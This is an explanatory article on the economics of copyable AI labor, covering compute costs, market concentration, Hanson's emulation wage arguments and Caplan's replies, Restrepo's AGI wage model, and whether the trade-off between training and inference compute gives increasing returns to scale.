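# How Cheaply Copyable AI Labor Changes Market Concentration and Bargaining Power

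## What is copyable AI labor, and what economics does it call for?

Copyable AI labor is work that a person might otherwise do, performed by copies of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Each copy is one running instance of the model working on one task, such as answering a customer or checking a set of accounts. The company that trained and owns the model can run as many copies at once as the available computers allow. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls this "synthetic labor", which a company may own and accumulate like capital but which performs tasks that economists have traditionally counted as labor.

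Skilled people take a long time to train, and each can be in only one place at a time. If a firm can get a second excellent worker by renting more computer time, the firms with the best models and the most computers might outgrow all others. Or small firms might gain the most, because they could rent expertise they could never have hired. People who sell the same skills may worry about their pay and their leverage with employers once the supply of those skills depends on computing power.

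### Copying a model

A trained model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers during training by running an enormous amount of computation over text and other data. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of specialized chips, which combine the parameters with incoming text and produce an answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A second copy uses the same parameters on more chips, so it has the first copy's skills without further training. Each copy still needs inference compute, the computation it uses whenever it works, which is separate from the training compute the developer used once.

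Know-how moves between people much more slowly. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) retells the case of the Japanese company Matsushita, whose engineers set out in 1985 to build a home bread-making machine but could not get the dough to bake evenly. Comparing X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves did not help. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, then spent months apprenticed to the head baker of an Osaka hotel, learning to stretch and twist the dough as the baker did, and another year working with the engineers to build that motion into the machine. Economists call such knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot spell it out. A model's skills are tacit too, since nobody can simply read them off the parameters, but an operator can move them to another machine by copying the file.

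Ordinary software is easy to copy, but each program has done only a narrow range of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) distinguishes AI from earlier automation by the kind of work it can do. Robots took over manual work that engineers could reduce to rules, and business software did the same for mental work. AI can do mental work for which nobody has managed to write the rules. In the paper's model of the economy, firms turn each unit of compute into one AI agent, and all agents have the same level of knowledge. Each person has one unit of time. A human expert can therefore apply her knowledge only during her own working hours, while firms can apply the AI's knowledge on every available chip at once.

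A second hire has one advantage over a second copy because people have different strengths. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates this with workers scored on coding and writing. Coders score 9 and 1, writers score 1 and 9, and a mixed team is far more productive than a team of either kind alone. Copies of one model have identical parameters, so they have the same weaknesses and may repeat each other's mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, warns against measuring capability by counting copies, because useful work also depends on local information, tools and permissions, and copies working in parallel may coordinate badly.

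### Cheap, but not free

Chips limit how many copies a company can run. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, roughly estimates that limit for OpenAI. It estimates that the company's model GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converts those tokens into days of human work in two ways. If people think at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day of work equals about 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5's output equals that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make its output equal to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate is more than a year old and covers only tasks that the model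 could already do, and its range is so wide that only the rough scale is informative.

By the same calculation, debugging that takes a software engineer an hour costs an employer $50 to $100, but it cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens when the model could do it.

Chatterji and colleagues describe advanced AI as turning scarce talent into an input whose cost per additional use is "very low (or zero)". Zero is at best a limiting case. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates the one-time cost of developing a model from the recurring costs of using it (inference, integration with other systems, maintenance, human oversight) and finds no support in the literature for a zero cost per use. The 2026 chip market supports this. Half of the chip-rental companies that analysts contacted for SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to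 open until August or September. AI companies rationed their services. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, OpenAI began charging business users of its coding product by the token instead of by the message, and the coding company Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas.

In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour. The rent had risen 22% in a month, apparently because firms could not get enough of the newer chips. The shortage has since eased, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Electricity is also a constraint, serious enough that Nvidia tracks available power and building sites around the world, as its chief executive explained in The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying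 to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*.

The cost of a copy therefore rises and falls with the price of computing. This is true even for a company that owns its chips, because it could rent out the chip time that each copy uses.

### Costs, concentration and market power

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and then $5 for every hour a copy works. The $1 billion is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much the company sells, and the $5 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more hour. The average cost is $105 an hour if customers buy 10 million hours, but only $6 if they buy 1 billion. A small rival with an equally expensive model would lose money if it matched the larger company's price.

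A firm has increasing returns to scale if doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. One-time costs are a common source of these returns, although the strength of the returns in AI depends on how output responds to training and inference compute together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points to another possible source, which is that a firm can copy an improvement in one of its AI agents to all the others. If the firm's marginal cost keeps falling as it grows, its industry will tend toward a few large firms.

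*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) compares AI agents with software, where a few companies dominate many product types because each extra copy costs so little, and contrasts both with cars and furniture. The comparison is useful but probably too strong. A word processor runs on the customer's own computer and costs its maker almost nothing after the sale, whereas a copy of a large model occupies expensive chips for as long as it works. The cost structure of copyable AI labor therefore lies somewhere between that of software and that of cars.

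Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales. The simplest measure is the share of the largest firm. Competition authorities more often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, as a comparison of two markets with four firms each makes clear:

| Market | Shares (%) | Squares | Index |
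|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal firms | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 625 + 625 + 625 + 625 | 2,500 |
| One dominant firm | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 | 5,200 |

The index approaches zero when there are very many small firms and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Under *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Both markets in the table are above that level. A market of five equal firms would also be above it, at 2,000, but a market of six equal firms would be just below it, at 1,667. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumed to harm competition if it adds more than 100 points in a market that is already highly concentrated. A merger between two of the small firms in the second market would add 200 points (twice the product of their shares).

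Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above marginal cost. It is usually measured by the markup, which is the price divided by marginal cost. If the company in the example charges $8 for an hour that costs it $5, its markup is 1.6. A business with high fixed costs needs some markup to break even. Even at 1 billion hours, the company must charge $6, a markup of 1.2, to recover what it spent on training. A price above marginal cost is therefore weak evidence of unusual profit. Outsiders also rarely know the marginal cost. Epoch AI's figure of $1 to $10 for an hour's debugging, for example, comes from the price OpenAI charged its customers, not from what it cost OpenAI to produce the tokens.

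A market can be concentrated without its leading firms having much power over prices. Imas and colleagues assume that new firms will enter any industry where entry is profitable. In their model, a giant firm can come to dominate an industry and still only break even, because a higher price would attract a competitor. Real entrants face obstacles that this assumption leaves out, so the result shows only that this outcome is possible. Hadfield and Koh argue more generally that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

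### Tasks, jobs and pay

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that each task goes to the person or machine that can do it more cheaply. The comparison has to include everything the employer pays for. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) says that firms automate when the full cost of an acceptable AI-assisted result is lower.

Suppose an accountant costs her firm $60 an hour and takes two hours to match a client's invoices to bank payments, for a total of $120. If an AI copy does the matching for $4 of compute and she spends half an hour checking the result, the total is $34, and the firm will use the copy. A dispute with the tax authority takes her three hours, or $180. A copy could draft the reply for $10, but if she must still spend three hours reading the file and another half hour correcting the draft, the total rises to $220. She therefore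 keeps that task, and her job, even though the copy now does the matching. Whether the firm ends up employing fewer accountants depends on its clients. Chatterji and colleagues note that automating part of a job can expand demand for the rest of it or lead to layoffs. If cheaper bookkeeping attracts enough new clients, there will be more disputes to handle, but if clients buy the same amount as before, the firm needs fewer accountants.

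Ide and Talamàs object that task models tend to overlook how firms organize people. In their model, an AI agent is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge and can fill a whole position, either as a routine worker or as the expert who handles problems that routine workers cannot solve. The task view fits better where a person must assemble and check the copies' work, while the whole-worker view becomes more realistic as copies carry out projects from start to finish.

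A worker's pay depends partly on her fallback, which is what she gets if she and the employer fail to agree, such as another job or unemployment benefits. The employer's fallback might be hiring someone else or, now, running a copy of an AI system. Bargaining power is how much of the gain from working together each side can secure, including the effect of these fallbacks. The wage premium is the pay a worker receives above what she could get elsewhere.

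A premium can exist without any bargaining. In one version of the example from Imas and colleagues, set before AI enters, each of six coders could get 0.25 by staying out of production, in units where one AI copy costs 1 to run. When they work together in a firm, each earns 1.49, a premium of 1.24. Competition produces this premium because buyers want far more output than six coders can supply, and nobody can make another coder.

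The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. It can fall while pay rises. If national income grows from 100 to 150 and workers' part grows from 60 to 75, their pay rises by a quarter but the labor share drops from 60% to 50%. In the economy that Ide and Talamàs describe, firms make no profit, so all income that does not go to workers goes to the owners of compute.

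### Three markets

Companies sell the use of AI models in one market. Firms that use those models sell goods and services in many others, and people sell their work in the labor market. Concentration in one of these markets does not necessarily mean concentration in another.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that three companies supply the models that accounting firms use, with shares of 60, 25 and 15%. The index for that market is 4,450. A thousand accounting firms of equal size rent copies from them, so the index for accounting services is 10. Accountants can find work at any of these firms or at banks, hospitals and government offices, so each employer does only a small part of the hiring. The model market is therefore highly concentrated, while the markets for accounting services and accountants' labor are not.

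The reverse could just as well happen. A dozen developers might publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, while one accounting firm wins 70% of all clients through its reputation and records. Accounting services would then be concentrated even though models were plentiful. Accountants might still have many possible employers in a large city, but hardly any in a town where the dominant firm has the only office.

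The markets do affect each other. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, expect that if a few companies control the most advanced AI, the firms that depend on it will face higher costs and lower profit margins. The thousand accounting firms could compete fiercely with one another while their AI suppliers kept much of the gain from cheap bookkeeping.

Theoretical work usually simplifies one market to study another. Ide and Talamàs let every firm use the same AI on equal terms, which makes wages easier to study but rules out a model owner with market power. Imas and colleagues let firms run any number of copies at a fixed compute cost. When their model produces a giant firm staffed by AI, that firm sells goods or services, and its size does not indicate how many companies train the AI models.

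## What happens to wages when a worker can be copied?

If a firm could copy a skilled worker in an afternoon, other people with the same skill could no longer earn more because it was scarce. The economist Robin Hanson examined this case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before AI could do skilled work. He imagined that engineers would scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He called the result an upload, and later an emulation or "em". It would have the scanned person's skills, memories and wishes, and a copy of it could start work at once.

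### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is an upload who practices contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson assumes for simplicity that she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether a lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and still be glad to exist.

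The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after it. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour. Most uploaded lawyers would refuse to create a copy who earned less than $60, a few would accept $20, and one would accept $10. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage. At $60 most of the uploads stop copying, but the few who accept less continue. Below $20 only one is still making copies, and she stops when the wage nears $10. By then, lawyers who will not work for $10 have left contract work. There are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them are copies of one person.

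The argument requires only that enough uploads, not necessarily most, be willing to copy themselves that they cannot conspire to keep wages up, as Hanson adds in a footnote. He also lists things that would slow the process. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time, and a trade that prizes creativity might suffer if all its members thought alike. In contract law, though, a large number of identical workers might find it easier to build a reputation.

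Hanson expected the wages of ordinary people to fall as well, while total wealth rose. He advised readers to own shares and property so they would not depend on their pay.

### What a copy costs

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage in each type of job falls to the cost of the hardware one emulation needs, plus that copy's share of the training cost and any extra reward needed to draw a second capable emulation into the job as a competitor.

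Suppose that hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $50 million, and each copy works for 8,000 hours before it needs retraining. A thousand copies work 8 million hours in total, so training adds $6.25 to the cost of each hour, for a total of $8.25. With 100,000 copies, training adds about 6 cents an hour, and the total is about $2.06. The last column of the table assumes that two suppliers each spend $50 million on training and split the work equally.

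| Copies in use | Hours worked | Cost per hour, one supplier | Cost per hour, two suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 million | $8.25 | $14.50 |
| 10,000 | 80 million | $2.63 | $3.25 |
| 100,000 | 800 million | $2.06 | $2.13 |

In the smallest market, a second supplier has little reason to enter at any price below $14.50, so the first can charge well above its own cost. In the largest, it can charge only a few cents above its cost. Once both suppliers have paid for training, each can gain customers by undercutting the other at any price above $2, and at $2 neither recovers its $50 million.

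Hanson suggested in 1994 that wages for trained uploads might stay above the marginal cost of a copy, just as companies sell software above marginal cost to recover what they spent on development. A family of copies might centralize its decisions about copying, so that no member could make extra copies and bring down the price.

Hanson defended the idea in a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he called all the copies of one person a "clan." The clan pays for training and marketing, and each copy owes it a fraction of its wages, so a copy cannot take a job that pays only for its hardware. A commenter objected that a copy facing deletion would rather break the contract and work for less. A single defector could then copy itself and wipe out the clan's margin. Hanson replied that clans without such contracts would fail to cover their fixed costs and go bankrupt. This explains why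 clans would want the contracts, but Hanson said little about how they would stop a determined defector. Even a clan that could enforce its contracts could not charge much more than the next-best clan would accept.

Hanson therefore expected wages to stay low even with few suppliers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicted that by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or at most about $8 an hour in the example. The 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages. He also predicted that the firms employing them would have higher market shares than today's firms but lower markups.

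### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, published ten objections to the book on Econlib in June 2016. One was that Hanson treats emulations as typical people, although employers would choose whom to copy. Caplan expected them to choose humble workaholics who would serve without complaint. He also expected owners to motivate copies by threatening them with pain or death. Employers rarely threaten free workers this way because the workers would quit, which an enslaved copy could not do.

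In a July post on Econlib, Caplan also argued that an employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and then demand as much from every other copy. Workers today usually know more about their own abilities than their employers do, which gives them some protection that copies of a tested mind would lose.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepted that emulations might be more submissive than people today, but said that human workers have also varied a great deal. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and they were still recognizably human. He argued that threats of pain are useful mainly for routine physical labor and do little for work that needs creativity or initiative. *The Age of Em* adds that low wages would leave slave owners little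 profit, because that profit is the gap between what a worker produces and what the worker costs to keep. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) called some statements in Hanson's summary of research on slavery "simply wrong".

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Caplan is about how docile emulations would be. As Hanson recounts in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged it 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same notes, and half of that came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like. Neither economist expected copies to be well paid. Hanson wrote in the same post that human wages are high today because human workers have so few substitutes.

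Caplan also disputed Hanson's prediction that an economy of emulations would double every month. He thought that zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources would prevent this, and said he would be amazed if emulations doubled even the annual growth rate. Hanson replied that similar obstacles had not stopped farming or industry from speeding up growth. If Caplan is right, hardware would stay scarce for longer and wages would fall more slowly.

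Caplan argued that people who owned most of the new economy would be rich, even if they never worked. But thousands of years of emulated life could pass in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in any human year would be around 40%. Hanson said that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that people would keep their wealth. Caplan did not expect a seizure either, because he thought the emulations would be too docile.

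### When the copies are AI models

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before AI could match people. In the io9 interview, he estimated that AI would need another two to four centuries to do so at the rate of progress veteran researchers had described to him. AI models arrived before emulations, and their economics differ from those of his emulated lawyers.

A lawyer has a reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept, and in Hanson's story the lowest reservation wage among lawyers sets a floor under pay for all of them. An AI model has no reservation wage, and its owner will run another copy whenever the work brings in more than the compute costs, so the floor is the price of compute.

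The owner also decides how many copies to run. Wages fell in Hanson's story because nobody could stop the most willing lawyer from copying herself. A model owner can stop adding copies when one more would reduce its profit. It is like Hanson's centralized family, but without members who might defect. The price of a copy's work therefore falls close to the cost of compute only if other companies offer similar models, or if someone obtains the parameters and runs the model independently. Hanson worried about the same kind of theft, since pirates with one stolen upload could run millions of copies.

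*The Age of Em* predicts that wages will make up a larger share of world income, because the copies are workers who earn wages. If AI models did the same work at the same price, the payments would instead go to the owners of models and chips, and labor's share of income would fall.

### Human pay and the price of compute

An employer who can rent a copy for $8.25 an hour will not pay a person $60 for identical work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who joined an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic in 2025, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that people know how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that compute grows without limit, markets are competitive, and doubling all labor and compute doubles output.

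For each kind of work, let α be the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's time. The amount of work done is then

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of human hours and Q is the compute used. A large α means that the work is expensive to automate.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow forever without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its value. Producing energy is a likely example. He calls other work, such as arts and crafts, supplementary because growth can continue without more of it. The number of people is fixed in his model, so if only people did a bottleneck task, their work would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until compute became cheaper. Firms therefore automate every bottleneck in the long run, although people may keep doing the same work alongside the machines.

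Once a worker can be copied, an hour of her work is worth the cost of the compute it saves. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2, and replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 3 chip-hours for invoice matching and 20 for tax disputes. She can earn $6 an hour matching invoices or $40 an hour on disputes, so she works on disputes. If the economy acquires ten times as many chips, she still earns $40. People in supplementary jobs that firms leave to humans earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

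Labor's share of income falls even though wages do not. If all work is a bottleneck, that share is H/(Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace everyone's work and Q is now the economy's total compute. If both are 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1%. In an extension of the model, compute also does scientific research, which keeps raising output per chip. The equations then imply that wages rise too, but more slowly than output, and that the labor share still approaches zero.

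Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. If a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages there. Competitive markets already put workers where they add most to output, so the move could not increase total output, and these workers must have been earning at least their old wages outside the zone. The argument covers only total wages, and individual workers can lose.

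It also depends on labor and compute being the only scarce resources. If production needs land or minerals, the people in the zone must compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the harm to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, includes a less optimistic scenario in which a fixed supply of such resources halts growth and wages collapse.

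Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, when today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could lose in the move from here to full automation. Past automation has lowered wages when it took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether workers would still receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. Finally, they warn that compute may grow more slowly than it has, which could greatly delay Restrepo's long-run outcome.

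Two other papers dispute that people would become unnecessary for growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical bottleneck tasks that no amount of compute can do. By Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, either growth would eventually stop or the value of that work would rise without limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people must still direct AI agents, check their work and accept liability for it, because unchecked agents would produce output that looks useful but is not. In both cases some scarce work is left for people, so the price of compute no longer caps all wages.

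How suddenly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate the cheapest tasks first and workers move gradually to others. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, pay can fall suddenly once someone works it out. Suppose no model can handle tax disputes, and accountants who can earn $90 an hour. Once a model can do an hour of that work with 20 chip-hours costing $40, their pay drops to $40 an hour at once, even though they might have been among the best-paid people in the economy until then.

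### Who gains from working with AI?

Restrepo considers a long run in which compute can do everything people can. Ide and Talamàs instead study an economy in which some people still know more than the AI and can earn more by working with it.

Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, the fraction of problems she can solve alone. A routine worker who gets stuck can ask an expert, but each question takes some of the expert's time. Better-informed workers ask fewer questions, so an expert can support more of them. Compute is plentiful, and the AI's knowledge is below 1, so it can't solve every problem.

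Ide and Talamàs distinguish autonomous AI agents, which can do routine work or give advice, from agents that can only advise. They call an autonomous AI basic if it knows about as much as someone who did routine work before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as an expert. The table gives wages at the two ends of the knowledge scale, calculated from the model's equations with the values from their figures. Answering a question takes half of an expert's working time, and each solved problem is worth 1.

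| Type of AI | AI's knowledge | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, autonomous | 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.85 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

A basic autonomous agent working alone solves 42.5% of its problems, so competition sets its rent at 0.425. A person with the same knowledge must accept the same wage, down from 0.58 before AI. This matches Restrepo's result, and people with the same knowledge as the AI are always worse off.

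The best expert gains because she can now supervise cheap agents. Each agent gets stuck on 57.5% of its problems, so she has time to support about 3.5 agents. She solves every problem they cannot, which earns her 0.575 per agent after rent, or 2 in total. The least knowledgeable people lose because the best experts have moved to supervising AI, leaving less able experts to help them. With advanced AI, the agents can act as experts themselves, and their help raises pay for the least knowledgeable above its level before AI.

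If the AI can only give advice, some chips sit idle and the rent on compute falls to zero. The least knowledgeable person then gets free help that solves 85% of her problems, and she keeps everything she produces. The best human expert earns less than she did without AI, since free advice competes with hers. Compared with allowing autonomous agents, a regulator who limited AI to an advisory role would therefore make pay more equal but reduce total output, because the idle chips would produce nothing.

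Autonomous AI raises total wages in this model, for much the same reason as in Restrepo's. If total wages fell, the firms that existed before AI could rehire their old workers at a profit, which competition rules out. The model does not include negotiation over pay.

The gains at the top also depend on the AI knowing less than the best people. If it could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose too. Ide and Talamàs normally assume that there is more work than people and AI agents together can do. When they let compute grow until this is no longer true, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

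## Does training once and running many copies give increasing returns?

Spreading the cost of training over more copies makes each hour of their work cheaper, but never cheaper than the inference compute it uses. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described a stronger effect, in which a company with more chips can also afford a larger training run, and the better-trained model needs less compute for the same work. They argue that if the company doubles its compute for both training and inference, its output could roughly quadruple.

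### Trading training for inference

The argument depends on developers being able to get the same work done by spending more on training and less on running the model, or the reverse. One way to do this is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on much more text. Training compute for a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it learns from, but the compute needed to run it depends mainly on the number of parameters. For a given training budget, developers get the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling. A developer that expects heavy use can go above that ratio. Training then costs more than it would for a larger model of the same quality, but each copy costs less to run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models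 have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla size by about half every 15 months.

Repeated sampling shifts cost from training a model to running it. An operator lets a weaker model try a task several times and keeps an answer that passes a check. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^k, so 22 attempts give a 90% chance. This works well for invoice matching, where the totals must agree, but much less well for a reply to the tax authority, because someone would have to read every draft.

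Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied overtraining and repeated sampling together. They fitted scaling formulas to 106 small models and fixed the total computation used for inference, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. The best model was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and was trained on far more text. Their score counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which leaves out the work of finding the right one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result for large models is an extrapolation.

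The rate of exchange between training and inference compute is called c. If a company cuts training compute tenfold and must raise inference compute tenfold to compensate, c is 1. If it must raise inference compute a hundredfold, c is 2. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists estimates by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of how much compute each technique can shift between the two. The table's last column gives the average c that these estimates imply.

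| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 |
| Searching ahead in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 |

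Erdil and Besiroglu take c to be around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Ruiloba Portilla's newer data are broadly consistent with this. On a test of graduate-level science, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the other models reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts c at about 1.4, but a 14-fold increase in tokens for a tenfold cut in training compute corresponds to a c of about 1.2. If the models with less training were also smaller, each of their tokens took less compute, and c would be lower still.

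### The derivation

Let T be the compute a company spends on training, I the compute it spends on inference, and f(T, I) the amount of work its copies do. Epoch AI's derivation needs two assumptions. With the model fixed, doubling inference compute runs twice as many copies and does twice as much work, so

f(T, I) = g(T) · I,

where g(T) is the work done per unit of inference compute. The company can also divide its training compute by any number x, multiply its inference compute by x^c, and still do the same work:

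f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c).

Now let x equal T. Training compute becomes 1, inference compute becomes I · T^c, and the first assumption gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c) = g(1) · I · T^c.

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), so any c above zero gives increasing returns. The multiplier is 4 if c is 1, and in the table it ranges from about 3 for overtraining to about 8 for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check.

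The same trade determines how a company should divide its compute. If c is 1, a company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could do the same work with 20 units instead of 101 by using 10 for each. In general, total compute is lowest when a fraction c/(1 + c) goes to training, which is half when c is 1. Training therefore remains a major expense even for a company that runs a very large number of copies, and duplicating it is costly.

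### Two firms or one?

Erdil and Besiroglu used their formula to study economic growth, but it also has implications for market concentration. Suppose that c is 1 and two firms each own half of the chips. Each firm has 2 units of compute and divides them equally between training and inference. The table compares this case with a merger and with an arrangement in which the firms pool their training compute but run their own copies.

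| Arrangement | Training compute per model | Inference compute per firm | Output per firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged firm | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two firms, separate models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two firms, one shared model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the two firms train separate models, each produces a quarter of what the merged firm would, and together they produce half. The whole loss comes from training twice, so it disappears if both firms run copies of one fully trained model. Total output doesn't depend on how many firms share the model, because output is proportional to inference compute. A thousand accounting firms could run copies and still produce 4 units in total.

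The formula therefore favors a single training run, but not a single employer. The market for models tends toward concentration because a developer with more chips has a lower cost per unit. If one developer has 60% of the chips and its only rival has 40%, the larger developer produces 2.25 times as much at a cost per unit that is a third lower. Whether its customers' industries also become concentrated depends on whether it rents out copies, and on what terms.

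### Where the returns run out

Developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that increasing returns survive even if this trade works only while the ratio of the two stays within fixed limits. A growing company can increase both together and keep that ratio roughly constant.

A more serious limit is that every task needs some minimum amount of compute. Producing a token, for example, must take at least about one arithmetic operation, so the compute per token cannot keep halving forever. Beyond some amount of training, a better model no longer reduces the compute a task needs.

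Suppose that amount is 1 unit in the two-firm example. The merged firm would then spend 1 unit on training and 3 on inference and produce 3, while the separate firms would still produce 2 in total. If each firm had 100 units of compute instead of 2, the separate firms would produce 198 in total and the merged firm 199, because merging still saves only the compute for one training run.

A firm will also probably have to lower its price to sell four times as much bookkeeping. If the price halves, revenue only doubles, the same increase as in compute, and if the price falls by three quarters, revenue does not grow at all. Falling prices limit what the larger firm gains from growth, but it still has lower unit costs than a smaller rival. The formula also holds only if twice as many copies can do twice as much useful work, however large the organization becomes.

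### The case for modest developers

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of rich developers will eventually shrink. They measure a model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of a text. Using published scaling laws, they write the loss as

L = 1.7 + 1,070/C^0.155,

where C is effective training compute, the number of arithmetic operations adjusted for better algorithms. More compute always lowers the loss, but by less and less, and no amount brings it below 1.7.

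The paper compares a leader with a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The table shows the equation's results.

| Years | Leader's spending | Leader's loss | Modest developer's loss | Gap |
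|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending. The gap in scores on a fixed test also peaks and then shrinks, since nobody can score above 100%. The leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

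The evidence for this was thin in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. Cheap access to good models helps the firms that rent them, but it does not show that a small developer can train a competitive model. Gundlach and colleagues also doubted that their argument would hold for models that learn from their own output or compete against one another.

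Erdil and Besiroglu measure the amount of work done, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure the quality of predictions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that a gap between developers can close on one measure and stay open on another. It proves that the gap always closes in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, and otherwise closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

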